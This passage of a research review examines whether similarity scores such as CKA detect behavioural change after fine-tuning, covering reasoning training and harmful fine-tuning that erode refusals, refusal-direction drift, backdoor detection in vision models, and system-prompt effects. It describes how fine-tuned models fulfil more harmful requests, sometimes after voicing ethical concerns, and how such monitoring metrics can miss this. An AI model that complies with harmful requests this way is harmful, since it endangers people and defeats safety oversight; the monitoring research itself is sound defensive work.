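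CKA between the mid-trained models and the same models after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998 at every layer, for all three models and all three kinds of text. The lowest score Runwal and colleagues tabulated was 0.9993. They also tested the models on 200 math problems held out from the reinforcement learning, sampling eight answers to each and calculating the share that were correct. The table shows these pass rates alongside the lowest CKA score at any layer on the GSM8K texts.

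| Model | Training stage | Lowest CKA, before vs. after | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | mid-training | about 0.63 | 16.9% | 75.5% |
| Granite 3.3 | reinforcement learning | 0.9997 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | mid-training | about 0.78 | 2.6% | 43.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | reinforcement learning | 0.9996 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | mid-training | about 0.41 | 66.6% | 61.6% |
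| Nemotron-H | reinforcement learning | 0.9993 | 61.6% | 83.0% |

In Nemotron-H, performance fell 5 points in the training stage that lowered CKA to 0.41 and rose more than 21 points in the stage that left CKA at 0.9993. For Granite and LLaMA, mid-training produced both the larger drop in CKA and the larger gain in math. A low CKA score shows that a model has changed, but not whether it has become better or worse at a task, and a high score doesn't rule out a large improvement.

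Granite learned more from reinforcement learning than its small gain in math shows. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score rose from 29.1 to 51.5 percent, and LLaMA's rose from 21.0 to 36.0 percent. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may somewhat overstate the effect of training.

The high scores are unlikely to come from a faulty measurement. Although 200 texts are few enough to inflate uncorrected CKA, the same procedure gave scores as low as 0.41 for mid-training. Runwal and colleagues also recomputed each score on 20 random samples of 100 texts, and the standard deviation was at most 0.0001, so the choice of texts within each collection hardly mattered. To show that a score of 0.9993 means a small change, they would need a baseline score from reinforcement learning that left the models' abilities unchanged.

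The weights also changed very little. In Granite, mid-training moved them by a Euclidean distance equal to 17.5 percent of their original size, and reinforcement learning moved them by 0.03 percent. About 96 percent of the parameters stayed within 1 percent of their previous values.

### How a tiny change can add a skill

A math answer from these models runs to a thousand tokens or more, so small changes have many chances to affect the result. If every token in a 1,100-token answer had the same chance of containing a mistake, and any mistake made the final answer wrong, a pass rate of 43.1 percent would correspond to 0.77 mistakes per thousand tokens, and 64.6 percent to 0.40. LLaMA's whole improvement could come from avoiding about one mistake in every 2,700 tokens. This is only a rough estimate, because real models correct some mistakes and some tokens matter far more than others. But it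 explains why a model can solve many more problems even though its activations are almost the same on nearly every token.

Runwal and colleagues interpret their results to mean that mid-training builds the representations and reinforcement learning makes adjustments within them. To test this, they also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. In Granite, it changed the weights by about as much as it had after mid-training (0.04 percent), but the final scores were about 37 points lower in math and 14 points lower in code. Granite's score on AIME, a difficult math competition, stayed near zero.

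They also report that reinforcement learning taught Granite to solve coding problems that it had failed in all 16 earlier attempts, which they take as evidence of new abilities. But a model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of failing 16 times in a row. The problems were also part of the training data. Some of the gain could therefore come from making rare successes more common.

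### Reasoning models used for text embeddings

If reinforcement learning leaves a model's representations nearly unchanged, it shouldn't help much with tasks that depend directly on them. Chan and colleagues tested this with text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and let a search engine find similar texts. They took four pairs of language models, each with a starting model and a version trained further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They removed the part that predicts tokens from every model, then used the same recipe to train both models in each pair to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings.

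The two models in each pair differed by −0.26 to +0.67 points on three benchmarks, which covered many languages, computer code and searches that require reasoning. A few of these differences were larger than the variation between training runs, but they were small and didn't consistently favor the reasoning models. For contrast, Chan and colleagues included a pair in which the second model had gone through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). It scored 12 points lower than the first model on the multilingual benchmark and slightly higher on the other two.

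Before the embedding training, they had compared the models with linear CKA, using individual tokens as rows. They concluded that reinforcement learning had preserved the overall shape of the representations but changed which tokens were closest to each other. Probes trained on the starting models also worked on the reasoning models. In the supervised pair, the overall shape was distorted and the probes worked less well.

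CKA and behavior agree in this comparison, since the models whose representations kept their overall shape also produced equally good embeddings. A high CKA score is more informative about embedding tasks, which depend on how texts are arranged relative to one another, than about a skill the model uses while writing a long answer. The evidence is limited because the supervised comparison rests on one pair of small models, and because the embedding training itself made the two models in each reasoning pair more alike, which could have removed differences that reinforcement learning had made.

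### Three explanations for a high score

CKA could stay high while behavior changes because the model learns to apply features it already has differently, or stops applying them. The activations could also change slightly along a direction that determines the behavior but accounts for little variance. Or they could change a lot, but on prompts, tokens or layers that the researchers didn't measure. These explanations can all be true of the same model.

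The choice of prompts probably doesn't explain why CKA missed the knowledge lost in unlearning, because Xu and colleagues measured CKA on the forget set itself. Training on unrelated text brought the knowledge back, which suggests that the model kept its existing structure and stopped using it. It remains unclear whether a small change in the activations or a change in the output matrix caused the failure. In the image models, Kim and colleagues locate the change in the classifier layer, which isn't part of the features that CKA compared.

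The results on reinforcement learning also favor the view that models reuse existing features. The same amount of training improved models much more if they had already gone through mid-training, and Chan and colleagues found that probes from the starting models still worked after training. A small change could still be decisive, since a model could learn to use its existing features by shifting its activations slightly along one direction. To test for such a direction, researchers would have to remove the difference between the activations before and after training along it and see whether the new skill disappeared. Neither group reports such an experiment.

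Of the possible explanations for the high CKA scores in the PRISM measurements, the hardest to rule out is that the inputs did not engage the skill. The models read math problems for the CKA comparison, but their gains appeared when they wrote solutions. Averaging over tokens could also hide a change within a problem, because a change at one token of a 50-token text moves the average by only a fiftieth as much. CKA was lowest on the math problems in all three models, which hints that the inputs matter, although the differences were at most 0.0006. A better test would give the original and fine-tuned versions of a model the same written solutions and compare their activations token by token, particularly where they predict different next tokens. If CKA fell sharply there, the high scores would mostly reflect the choice of inputs. If it stayed near 0.999, a small decisive change would be the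 more likely explanation.

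## Before-and-after measurements: refusals and other safety behavior

None of the sources used here reports a CKA or CCA score near one for a model that stopped refusing harmful requests after further training. The example of a chat model that scores 0.99 but answers harmful requests is therefore an inference from the deletion formula, from interventions in which a single direction controlled most refusals, and from the near-one scores of models that had lost knowledge or gained skill at math.

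*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct evidence. It reports both CKA and the rate of harmful answers for two chat models before and after fine-tuning. However, the models still declined most harmful requests, and CKA in their later layers was far below one. Other researchers compared the loss of refusals with changes along particular directions rather than with CKA.

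### Reasoning training that weakened safety

Zhu and colleagues studied reasoning-induced misalignment, in which training on harmless reasoning problems makes a model more willing to carry out harmful requests. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter (3B) and 7-billion-parameter (7B) versions of Qwen 2.5 Instruct on worked solutions to math, coding and general problems. To measure safety, they gave the models 300 harmful prompts from the HEx-PHI benchmark and had another language model judge whether each answer fulfilled the request. They also tested the models on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and on the GPQA science questions.

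| Measure | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 10.0% | 20.3% | 13.3% | 25.3% |
| SafetyBench accuracy | 69.1% | 57.9% | 79.5% | 76.5% |
| GPQA accuracy | 29.7% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 35.7% |

The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled roughly doubled, while their science scores hardly moved. Judging errors don't explain the increase, since repeated judging of the same answers changed the rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. But the paper's introduction overstates the loss by describing a drop in the refusal rate from over 90 percent to chance. After training, about 80 percent of the 3B model's answers still did not fulfill the request. The drop to an uninformative level was in the accuracy of a probe used to predict refusals from the model's activations.

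### The ratio of harmful to harmless change

For the CKA comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran the 300 harmful prompts and 300 ordinary instructions through each model before and after training, and recorded the activations at the last token. They computed linear CKA separately for the two sets and divided the distances:

$$r=\frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}$$

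A ratio above 1 means the layer's representation changed more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The harmless prompts provide a baseline from the same pair of models. The table gives the scores for selected layers, numbered from 0.

| Model | Layers | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, harmless prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0–11 | 0.966–0.999 | 0.972–0.999 | 0.76–2.21 |
| 3B | 12–16 | 0.929–0.951 | 0.918–0.946 | 0.85–0.95 |
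| 3B | 20–26 | 0.775–0.920 | 0.844–0.957 | 1.45–2.27 |
| 3B | 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7B | 0–4 | 0.961–0.999 | 0.956–0.999 | 0.82–1.20 |
| 7B | 15–19 | 0.763–0.846 | 0.814–0.883 | 1.25–1.50 |
| 7B | 27 (last) | 0.674 | 0.576 | 0.77 |

CKA fell well below one in these models, so it did detect a large change, but it didn't show that the change was specific to harmful prompts. In the last layer of the 3B model, the scores for harmful and harmless prompts are almost equal, and in the 7B model the representations of harmless prompts changed more. Someone who saw only the score of 0.459 could conclude that safety had collapsed, but the model had changed just as much on requests for recipes or summaries.

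A change in answer format probably explains much of this. The original models never began an answer with a marked reasoning trace, a passage that works through the problem before the reply. After training, the 3B model did so for 46 percent of the harmful prompts and the 7B model for 60 percent. The late-layer activations at a prompt's last token help determine how the answer begins, so a new kind of opening would change them regardless of the request.

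The ratio peaks at 2.27 in layer 23 of the 3B model, where CKA is 0.819 on harmful prompts and 0.920 on harmless ones. It is hard to say how unusual that is, because uncorrected CKA on 300 prompts and 2,048 neurons can be well above zero by chance. If this upward bias differs between the two sets of prompts, it will distort the ratio.

Zhu and colleagues also had models that could have served as a better baseline. When they fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on the same kind of data, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled fell slightly, from 7.0 percent to 6.3 percent in one run and 4.7 percent in another. Their layer-by-layer CKA tables cover only the two models that became less safe. If the ratio also rose to 1.5 or 2 in the 14B model, such a rise would be a poor indicator of lost safety.

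### What a single score would have hidden

If the team with the chat model had averaged CKA over all layers, it would have reported one number per model for each type of prompt. From the published tables, the 3B model's average is 0.847 on harmful prompts, slightly below its 0.873 on harmless ones. The 7B model's average is 0.854 on harmful prompts and 0.846 on harmless ones. The team would therefore have concluded that the 7B model changed slightly less on harmful prompts, even though it changed 25 to 50 percent more on them in layers 15 to 19.

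A similarity score from a single layer can also be misleading. At layer 5 of the 3B model, CKA on harmful prompts is 0.974, which many readers would call high, even though the rate of harmful answers has doubled.

Putting all 600 prompts into one matrix has a less obvious effect. Zhu and colleagues don't report such a pooled score, but a calculation shows what could happen. A probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with about 98 percent accuracy both before and after training, so the gap between the two groups may be a large component that both versions of the model share. Let *g* be the variance of that component, *S* the sum of the squared variances of all the others, and *c* the CKA of the representation without the gap. If *g* and *S* are the same in both versions, and the gap lies along a direction that the other components don't use, then

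$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{g^2+cS}{g^2+S}$$

When *c* is 0.82 and $g^2$ is twice *S*, the pooled score is 0.94. The more clearly both versions distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, the less the score reflects any other change. The score also depends on the share of harmful prompts in the matrix, which determines *g*.

Separate scores instead miss any shift that all 300 harmful prompts share, because centering removes it. A pooled matrix would retain part of that shift.

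Zhu and colleagues measured such a shift by other means. They estimated a safety direction $\hat S$ in each layer, the average difference between the original model's activations on a refusal and on a compliant answer to the same harmful request. The displacement of a prompt is the part of its change that lies along this direction:

$$d=(h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}})\cdot\hat S$$

In layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model, activations on harmful prompts moved away from refusal, with an average displacement of −7.08. The CKA score for harmful prompts does not measure this average displacement.

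### Whether the ratio finds the important layers

Zhu and colleagues use the ratio to decide which layers matter for safety. In the 3B model, the ratio is nearly as high in layer 6 (2.21) as at its peak in layer 23, but they dismiss the early values as noise because both distances there are tiny. They may be right, since the ratio of two tiny distances is unstable. But by the deletion formula, a decisive component could be completely lost even if the distance is only 0.02. Recomputing the ratio on random halves of the prompts would show whether the high early values are stable.

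Their second argument for the later layers comes from the probe that predicted refusals. Layer 18 was the first layer of the original 3B model where the probe was more accurate than always guessing "refuse" (92.3 versus 91.7 percent), a lead of about two prompts out of 300. The original model refused so often that the probe had only about 26 fulfilled requests from which to learn the difference, so its collapse after fine-tuning is weaker evidence than it sounds.

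A better test was to hold the activations in place during training. Zhu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on the squared displacement in chosen layers. In the 7B model, a penalty on the five layers at the peak of the ratio reduced the rate of harmful answers from 25.3 to 11.3 percent, below the original 13.3 percent. In the 3B model, the same approach mostly failed:

| Layers with the penalty, 3B model | Harmful requests fulfilled | SafetyBench accuracy |
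|---|---|---|
| none | 20.3% | 57.9% |
| 20–26 (peak of the ratio) | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| 20–21 | 14.3% | 46.0% |
| 19–32 | 10.0% | 69.6% |

Applying the penalty to only two of the seven peak layers reduced harmful answers more than applying it to all seven, but it damaged safety knowledge. Full recovery required applying the penalty to fourteen layers. When the penalty held only the peak layers in place, activations in the later layers still moved along the safety direction. In the 7B model, extending the penalty by four layers raised the rate of harmful answers again, to 19.3 percent. The ratio therefore identified a useful set of layers in one model but an inadequate set in the other.

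The penalty is still the study's best evidence that movement along the safety direction contributes to the harm, but it isn't conclusive because the penalty also changed how the models answered. With the penalty, the 7B model began 18 percent of its answers to harmful prompts with a reasoning trace, compared with 60 percent without it, so it may have become safer simply by picking up less of the new format. The penalty had the opposite effect on the 3B model, which used a trace every time.

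The correlational evidence is less clear. The harmfulness score changed for about a third of the 300 prompts. Among those, the displacement had a rank correlation with the change in score of 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues interpret this to mean that prompts pushed further from the safety direction produced more harmful answers. But their definition gives movement away from safety a negative sign, so the correlation should be negative under that interpretation, unless they subtracted the later harmfulness score from the earlier one, and they don't specify the order.

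### Refusal openings and harmfulness directions

A model's first few words often show whether it will refuse, and researchers can compute the probability of those words without sampling an answer. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, as one of several measurements on five models that can write code and have 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compiled 22 typical refusal openings, computed the probability of each opening for 48 harmful requests, and added the probabilities together.

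After harmful fine-tuning, the average probability of opening with a refusal fell from between 0.52 and 0.92, depending on the model, to between 0.03 and 0.07. On three benchmarks of malicious coding requests, the average rate of successful attacks rose from 52 to 95 percent. These changes are much larger than those in the reasoning study, although the original models already complied with about half of the coding requests.

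Tian and colleagues also estimated a harmfulness direction in each model from 48 harmful and 48 benign requests. Fine-tuning rotated this direction by an average of 54.4°, and by as much as 72° in Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine of 54.4° is 0.58, so if the signal keeps its size and later layers still read along the old direction, they receive only 58 percent of it.

Tian and colleagues found that the component separating harmful from harmless requests rotated as the model lost nearly all of its refusal openings. Linear CKA ignores rotations, so it would stay at exactly 1 if the only change were that this component turned toward a direction no other component uses. Tian and colleagues did not compute CKA, and real fine-tuning presumably changes other things in the layer too.

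After fine-tuning, the late layers of three of the models still contained information about whether a request was harmful. New probes trained on those layers separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly, with an AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random benign one) above 0.97. Yet the same three models complied with 97 to 98 percent of the harmful requests in one of the benchmarks. The high AUC is compatible with the large angle because a new probe can learn the direction after it has turned.

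The closest baseline for the angle after harmless fine-tuning comes from models fine-tuned on the same harmful data with a defense that Tian and colleagues designed to preserve refusals. In these models the direction turned by 20.4° on average, and the probability of opening with a refusal was 0.34 to 0.77. Smaller rotation went with better-preserved refusals, but the defense changed the whole course of training, so the comparison doesn't show that the rotation caused the loss of refusals. Part of each angle may also be estimation error, because there were only 96 requests and thousands of neurons.

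The fine-tuned models still refused some requests. On a test of safe prompts, they refused 59 percent on average, up from 4 percent before fine-tuning. They answered harmful coding requests and refused many harmless prompts, which partly resembles the reversed component in the four-component example. A team that counted refusals without checking which prompts were refused could have concluded that the behavior was intact.

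Tian and colleagues selected between 1,498 and 4,524 neurons per model whose activity had helped identify harmful requests, and found that 44 to 55 percent of them became less active after harmful fine-tuning. This measurement is less informative than it looks, because random changes would also have made about half of the neurons less active.

### Drift in the refusal subspace

An angle between two directions describes refusal incompletely if several directions control it. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, therefore start from a cone of refusal directions. They extract *k* perpendicular directions from one layer of the original model and collect them in a matrix $B_0$. During fine-tuning they track how much of a harmful prompt's activation vector *h* lies in the subspace that these directions span. Their measure of alignment simplifies to

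$$\mathrm{Align}(h)=\frac{\|B_0^\top h\|}{\|h\|}$$

To see whether the subspace itself has moved, they extract a new set of directions $B_t$ from the partly fine-tuned model and compare the two:

$$\mathrm{Drift}=1-\frac1k\,\|B_0^\top B_t\|_*$$

Drift is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. For a single direction, it is 1 minus the cosine of the angle the direction turns, so a turn of 54.4° would give 0.42. A third quantity, interference, is the share of a training step's effect on the activations that falls inside the original subspace. For a subspace of *k* directions in a layer of *d* neurons, a step in a random direction would give about $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.03 for four directions among 4,096 neurons.

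Asif and Amiri measured these quantities in Llama 3.1 8B while fine-tuning it on a very small set of harmful examples. Alignment fell, while drift and interference rose along with the attack success rate. After fine-tuning, the model refused only 25 to 31 percent of the requests in three safety benchmarks, and Gemma 2 9B refused 26 to 33 percent after the same fine-tuning. Quantities that rise or fall steadily during the same training run will be correlated even if none causes another. The curves therefore show when the geometry changed, but not that this change made the model refuse less often.

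Alignment uses uncentered activations, so it can detect a shared shift that CKA misses. But alignment and drift don't depend on sign, so neither would change if fine-tuning reversed every activation within the refusal subspace. The individual coordinates of $B_0^\top h$ retain the sign, and Asif and Amiri propose examining those as well.

Their method, RefusalGuard, penalizes changes to the activations only inside the original refusal subspace. With it, both models still refused at least 97 percent of the harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning. This supports their account more strongly than the curves do. However, accuracy on grade-school math was 9 to 10 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so the penalty may have slowed learning in general, including learning from the harmful examples. Applying the same penalty to a random subspace of equal size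 would help to separate this effect from the effect of protecting the refusal subspace.

### Training that strengthens refusals

Distances between activations can also be informative when training makes a model safer. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used two methods to train chat models to refuse jailbreak prompts. Full-parameter training could change every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trained only small matrices added to the original weights. For 400 benign and jailbreak instructions, they measured the Euclidean distance between the last-token activations before and after training.

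LoRA moved the activations of jailbreak prompts further than full-parameter training did, but moved those of benign prompts less. It also preserved general ability better. In Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 40 to 8 percent and left the score for open-ended conversation almost unchanged, at 7.64 compared with 7.65. A team that measured only benign prompts would have found less movement in the LoRA model than in the full-parameter one, even though the LoRA model's behavior on harmful prompts had changed greatly.

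Euclidean distance detects offsets and rotations that don't affect CKA, but it depends on the size of the activations, so raw distances aren't comparable across layers.

### Failures after the first token

CKA at the last prompt token describes the model just before it begins to answer, but a refusal can fail later. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on a second harmful dataset and tested it on 110 harmful requests. This time the probability of opening with a refusal stayed at 0.3 or higher for every request. The table shows how often the model began to refuse but then produced harmful content.

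| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Harmful content after the opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even in the group where refusals were most probable, more than two thirds of the answers turned harmful. Measuring only the first words would have made this model look fairly safe. This result comes from one model and one dataset, but it shows that where we measure matters as much as which index we use.

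The reasoning-trained models also failed mainly after the prompt. In the 3B model, 41.7 percent of answers with a reasoning trace were harmful, compared with 1.9 percent of those without one. For the 7B model, the figures were 39.2 and 4.2 percent. Zhu and colleagues read the traces behind the harmful answers and found that 67 percent explicitly mentioned safety or ethical concerns before the model went on to help. The activations at the last prompt token may already indicate that a trace is about to begin, but the reasoning that leads from those concerns to a harmful answer comes hundreds of tokens later.

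## Comparisons across many models: does the score track behavior?

One model with a high similarity score and changed behavior shows that an index can fail, but not how often. To find out, researchers correlate scores with behavior across many models. Ding and colleagues did this mainly with BERT. Later studies cover more indices and more kinds of models, and some of their results favor the indices.

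### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *RESI*, tested 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures that classify images, text or the nodes of graphs. For two of the six tests in their benchmark, called ReSi, they trained ten models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and compared the last hidden layer of every pair. They then checked how well the scores predicted three differences in what the models output:

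- The accuracy difference is the gap between the two models' shares of correct answers.
- Disagreement is the share of inputs for which the two models choose different classes.
- Output divergence is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' class probabilities, so it also reflects changes in confidence.

Accuracy difference is the coarsest of the three. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time have no accuracy difference, but they can disagree on up to 20 percent of the inputs. Two chat models could likewise refuse equally often but refuse different requests.

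The table shows rank correlations for one model and dataset from each field. A positive value means that pairs with more similar representations also behaved more similarly.

| Measure | BERT, sentiment: accuracy | BERT, sentiment: divergence | ResNet-18, images: accuracy | ResNet-18, images: divergence | GraphSAGE, graph: accuracy | GraphSAGE, graph: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
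| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.38 |

For BERT, CKA did not predict which pairs differed in accuracy, but it partly predicted which pairs differed in their output probabilities. The second result counts in CKA's favor because output probabilities are a more detailed measurement than accuracy, and models that differ only in their seed may have nearly the same accuracy. However, the correlations are uncertain because the 45 pairs come from only ten models.

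In other tests, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of models to behave differently. In one test, they added a special token to each sentence that gave away the correct label in some or all of the training examples. Models trained with a reliable token learned to depend on it. A good index should score two models from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. The researchers measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and would be about 0.29 for random scores on three groups of five models. CKA reached 1.00 on the equivalent test with images but only 0.38 with BERT, and no measure exceeded 0.64 with BERT. So an index can do little better than chance at detecting whether a language model has learned to rely on a particular token.

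Across all the tests, CKA ranked first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Klabunde and colleagues therefore recommend CKA, or a related measure called distance correlation, for language models. This is sensible advice for a team that has decided to use such a measure, but ranking first of 24 doesn't make a measure accurate enough to certify a model.

### Vision models that differ widely

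The correlations are higher when the models differ more. Bo, Soni and colleagues compared 19 vision models on 20 sets of images, including silhouettes, faces and flowers, in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024). They trained a linear readout on each model's activations, then measured how similar the readouts' answers and mistakes were. For each set of images, they correlated this behavioral similarity with representational similarity.

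| Measure | Average correlation with behavioral similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.53 |
| Linear regression from one model to the other | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Representational similarity analysis compares the same kind of table as CKA does, but by the rank order of the entries. The top three measures all compare the overall arrangement of the inputs, and their scores track behavior far better than the scores of the two that allow more flexible matching.

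This is the strongest result in favor of CKA and Procrustes distance, but two features of the study help explain it. The study measured behavior by the answers of newly trained readouts, and Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA is itself an average agreement between readouts. The collection also included untrained versions of four networks, so 60 of the 171 pairs combine a trained network with an untrained one. Procrustes distance and all the behavioral measures clearly separated trained from untrained networks. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on such coarse distinctions and did not fully explore subtler ones. The difference between a chat model before and after fine-tuning is one of the subtler ones.

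### System prompts in 17 language models

In language models, the highest correlation comes from an experiment that didn't change any weights. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 17 chat models (1.5 to 72 billion parameters) with 20 system prompts and 100 everyday queries. For every layer, they computed linear CKA between the activations with and without each system prompt. They defined penetration as the share of layers where the average CKA fell below 0.95.

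They also measured how much each model's answers varied from one system prompt to another, using ROUGE-L, a score for overlap in wording. Across the 17 models, penetration had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.761 with this variation. The prompts altered 69 percent of the layers in OLMo 2 7B, whose answers varied most, and 4 percent in SmolLM2 1.7B, whose answers varied much less. Some system prompts dictated an output format, which changes the wording almost automatically, but the correlation was still 0.645 without those prompts.

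The result shows that CKA can track behavior across a varied set of language models. But the study compares each model with itself under different prompts, whereas the team with the chat model wants to compare different weights under the same prompts. Each model also contributes only one point, averaged over all 20 system prompts, so the correlation doesn't show whether CKA would detect the effect of any particular prompt.

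The results for safety prompts suggest that the score might not track behavior. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts altered an average of 50 percent of the layers, while safety prompts altered 7 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of minimal prompts such as "You are an AI." Yet a probe identified the category of the system prompt at every layer, with an average accuracy of 98 percent, compared with 21 percent by chance. The activations therefore contained readable information about the safety prompt even where CKA stayed near one.

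Usama and Chang also compared prompts that told the model to refuse harmful requests with one that told it that it had no restrictions. The instructions have opposite meanings, but their CKA scores rose and fell across the layers in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.997. The researchers conclude that both use the same computational pathways. The scores don't establish this, because two prompts could push activations in opposite directions and produce identical scores. In addition, the queries covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, so a rule about refusing violent or illegal requests rarely applied.

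### Finding backdoors by searching for inputs

CKA can also reveal a narrow change if researchers use the right inputs. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, consider a customer who orders the same model from two training companies and suspects that one of them has inserted a backdoor. Their method works as follows:

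1. They overlay a pattern on ordinary images and adjust it until the CKA between the two models is as low as possible and the outputs shift toward what an attacker would want.
2. If this succeeds, they fine-tune both models briefly on clean data.
3. They flag a model as backdoored if the fine-tuning lowers the pattern's success rate by more than 20 percentage points, since clean data tends to weaken a real backdoor.

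In the fourth layer of a ResNet-18, CKA was 0.872 for clean models and 0.427 for backdoored ones, compared with 0.974 and 0.945 in the first layer. On small images, the full method, which includes a fine-tuning step, identified 97.5 to 100 percent of the backdoored ResNet-18 models, with at most 5 percent false alarms. Without that step, false alarms reached 10 to 30 percent in the settings Wang and colleagues tested, so low CKA alone was not a reliable sign of a backdoor.

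Wang and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that CKA is proportional to how consistently two models perform a task. This can't be true in general, because deleting a small component can destroy a behavior while CKA stays near one. Their experiments support the narrower claim that CKA can expose a backdoor when someone has searched for inputs on which the two models diverge. CKA computed on a fixed set of ordinary images may miss the backdoor, because a backdoored model is designed to behave normally on ordinary inputs.

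### High similarity between models that answer differently

Other results count against reading CKA as a measure of behavior. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from different families on 800 problems in math, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The study computed CKA at the last token of the prompt for each pair of 14 models, and added two larger models to check the effect of size.

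If CKA tracked behavior, two models should be more similar on problems where they give the same answer. The researchers found the opposite:

| Problems included | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Both models give the same answer | 0.906 |
| The models give different answers | 0.951 |
| Both answers are correct | 0.897 |
| One answer is correct | 0.935 |
| Both answers are wrong | 0.959 |

Models also had more similar representations on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Math was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems make attention spread more evenly over the prompt, so models can differ less. They suggest that math has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike.

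Some of these differences may come from group size, because uncorrected CKA is higher with fewer prompts and the number of problems on which two models agree varies from pair to pair. The comparison between hard and easy problems is more reliable, because it used 201 and 224 problems and a nearest-neighbor measure gave the same result.

The researchers also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The low score in the layers closer to the answer partly supports the index. However, the paper elsewhere reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the low figure probably depends on how the researchers grouped the layers. Randomly initialized models scored 0.864 with one another, while trained models scored 0.612. A high score between two language models can therefore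 come largely from their shared architecture.

### Representations that change without changing refusals

An index can also show a large change when the behavior of interest stays the same, as Davari and colleagues found with image classifiers. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed four models while fine-tuning them on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or both. They used persistent homology instead of CKA. This method describes the shape of a cloud of points by connecting points within a certain distance of each other, then gradually increasing that distance and recording when separate clusters merge and when loops appear and close.

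At each checkpoint, the researchers applied this method to the last-token activations for 750 prompts. The shape changed most early in training and then settled. In three of the models, the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at about 2 to 3 percent throughout. In the fourth, Phi-3, it rose to between 8 and 40 percent, depending on the training data.

The three models with stable refusal rates were base models that had hardly refused anything before fine-tuning, so the experiment couldn't show a loss of refusals in them. Phi-3, by contrast, had already learned to follow instructions. Malhotra and colleagues did find that fine-tuning changed the base models' next-token probabilities, a change in behavior that the refusal rate didn't reflect.

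### Similar scores, different damage

Few of these comparisons involve fine-tuning a single model in several ways. Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, does this with E5, a text encoder used for search. One kind of fine-tuning taught the model to match questions with relevant passages, which resembles its original training. The other taught it to fill in missing words. Tonmoy also added random noise to the original model's weights as a separate test. The table gives each altered model's CKA with the original and its change in search quality, in percentage points, on two benchmarks.

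| Change to the model | CKA | MS MARCO | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passages, low-rank training | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Matching passages, all weights trained | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Missing words, Wikipedia | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Missing words, MS MARCO text | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

For this model, ranking by CKA nearly matches ranking by damage, with a rank correlation of 0.9 on either benchmark. Tonmoy therefore goes too far, at least here, in concluding that the size of the change in a representation predicts neither the direction nor the size of the change in performance. But CKA is a poor guide to how much damage to expect. From the first row to the third, CKA falls by 0.030 and the MS MARCO loss grows by less than one point. From the third row to the fourth, CKA falls by only slightly more, 0.034, but the loss grows by seven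 points.

Lower similarity can also accompany a larger improvement. In BERT, training to predict missing words preserved 84 percent of each text's nearest neighbors and improved NFCorpus search by about 1 point, while training on matching passages preserved only 32 percent and improved search by 16 points.

### Why a good correlation can miss a narrow change

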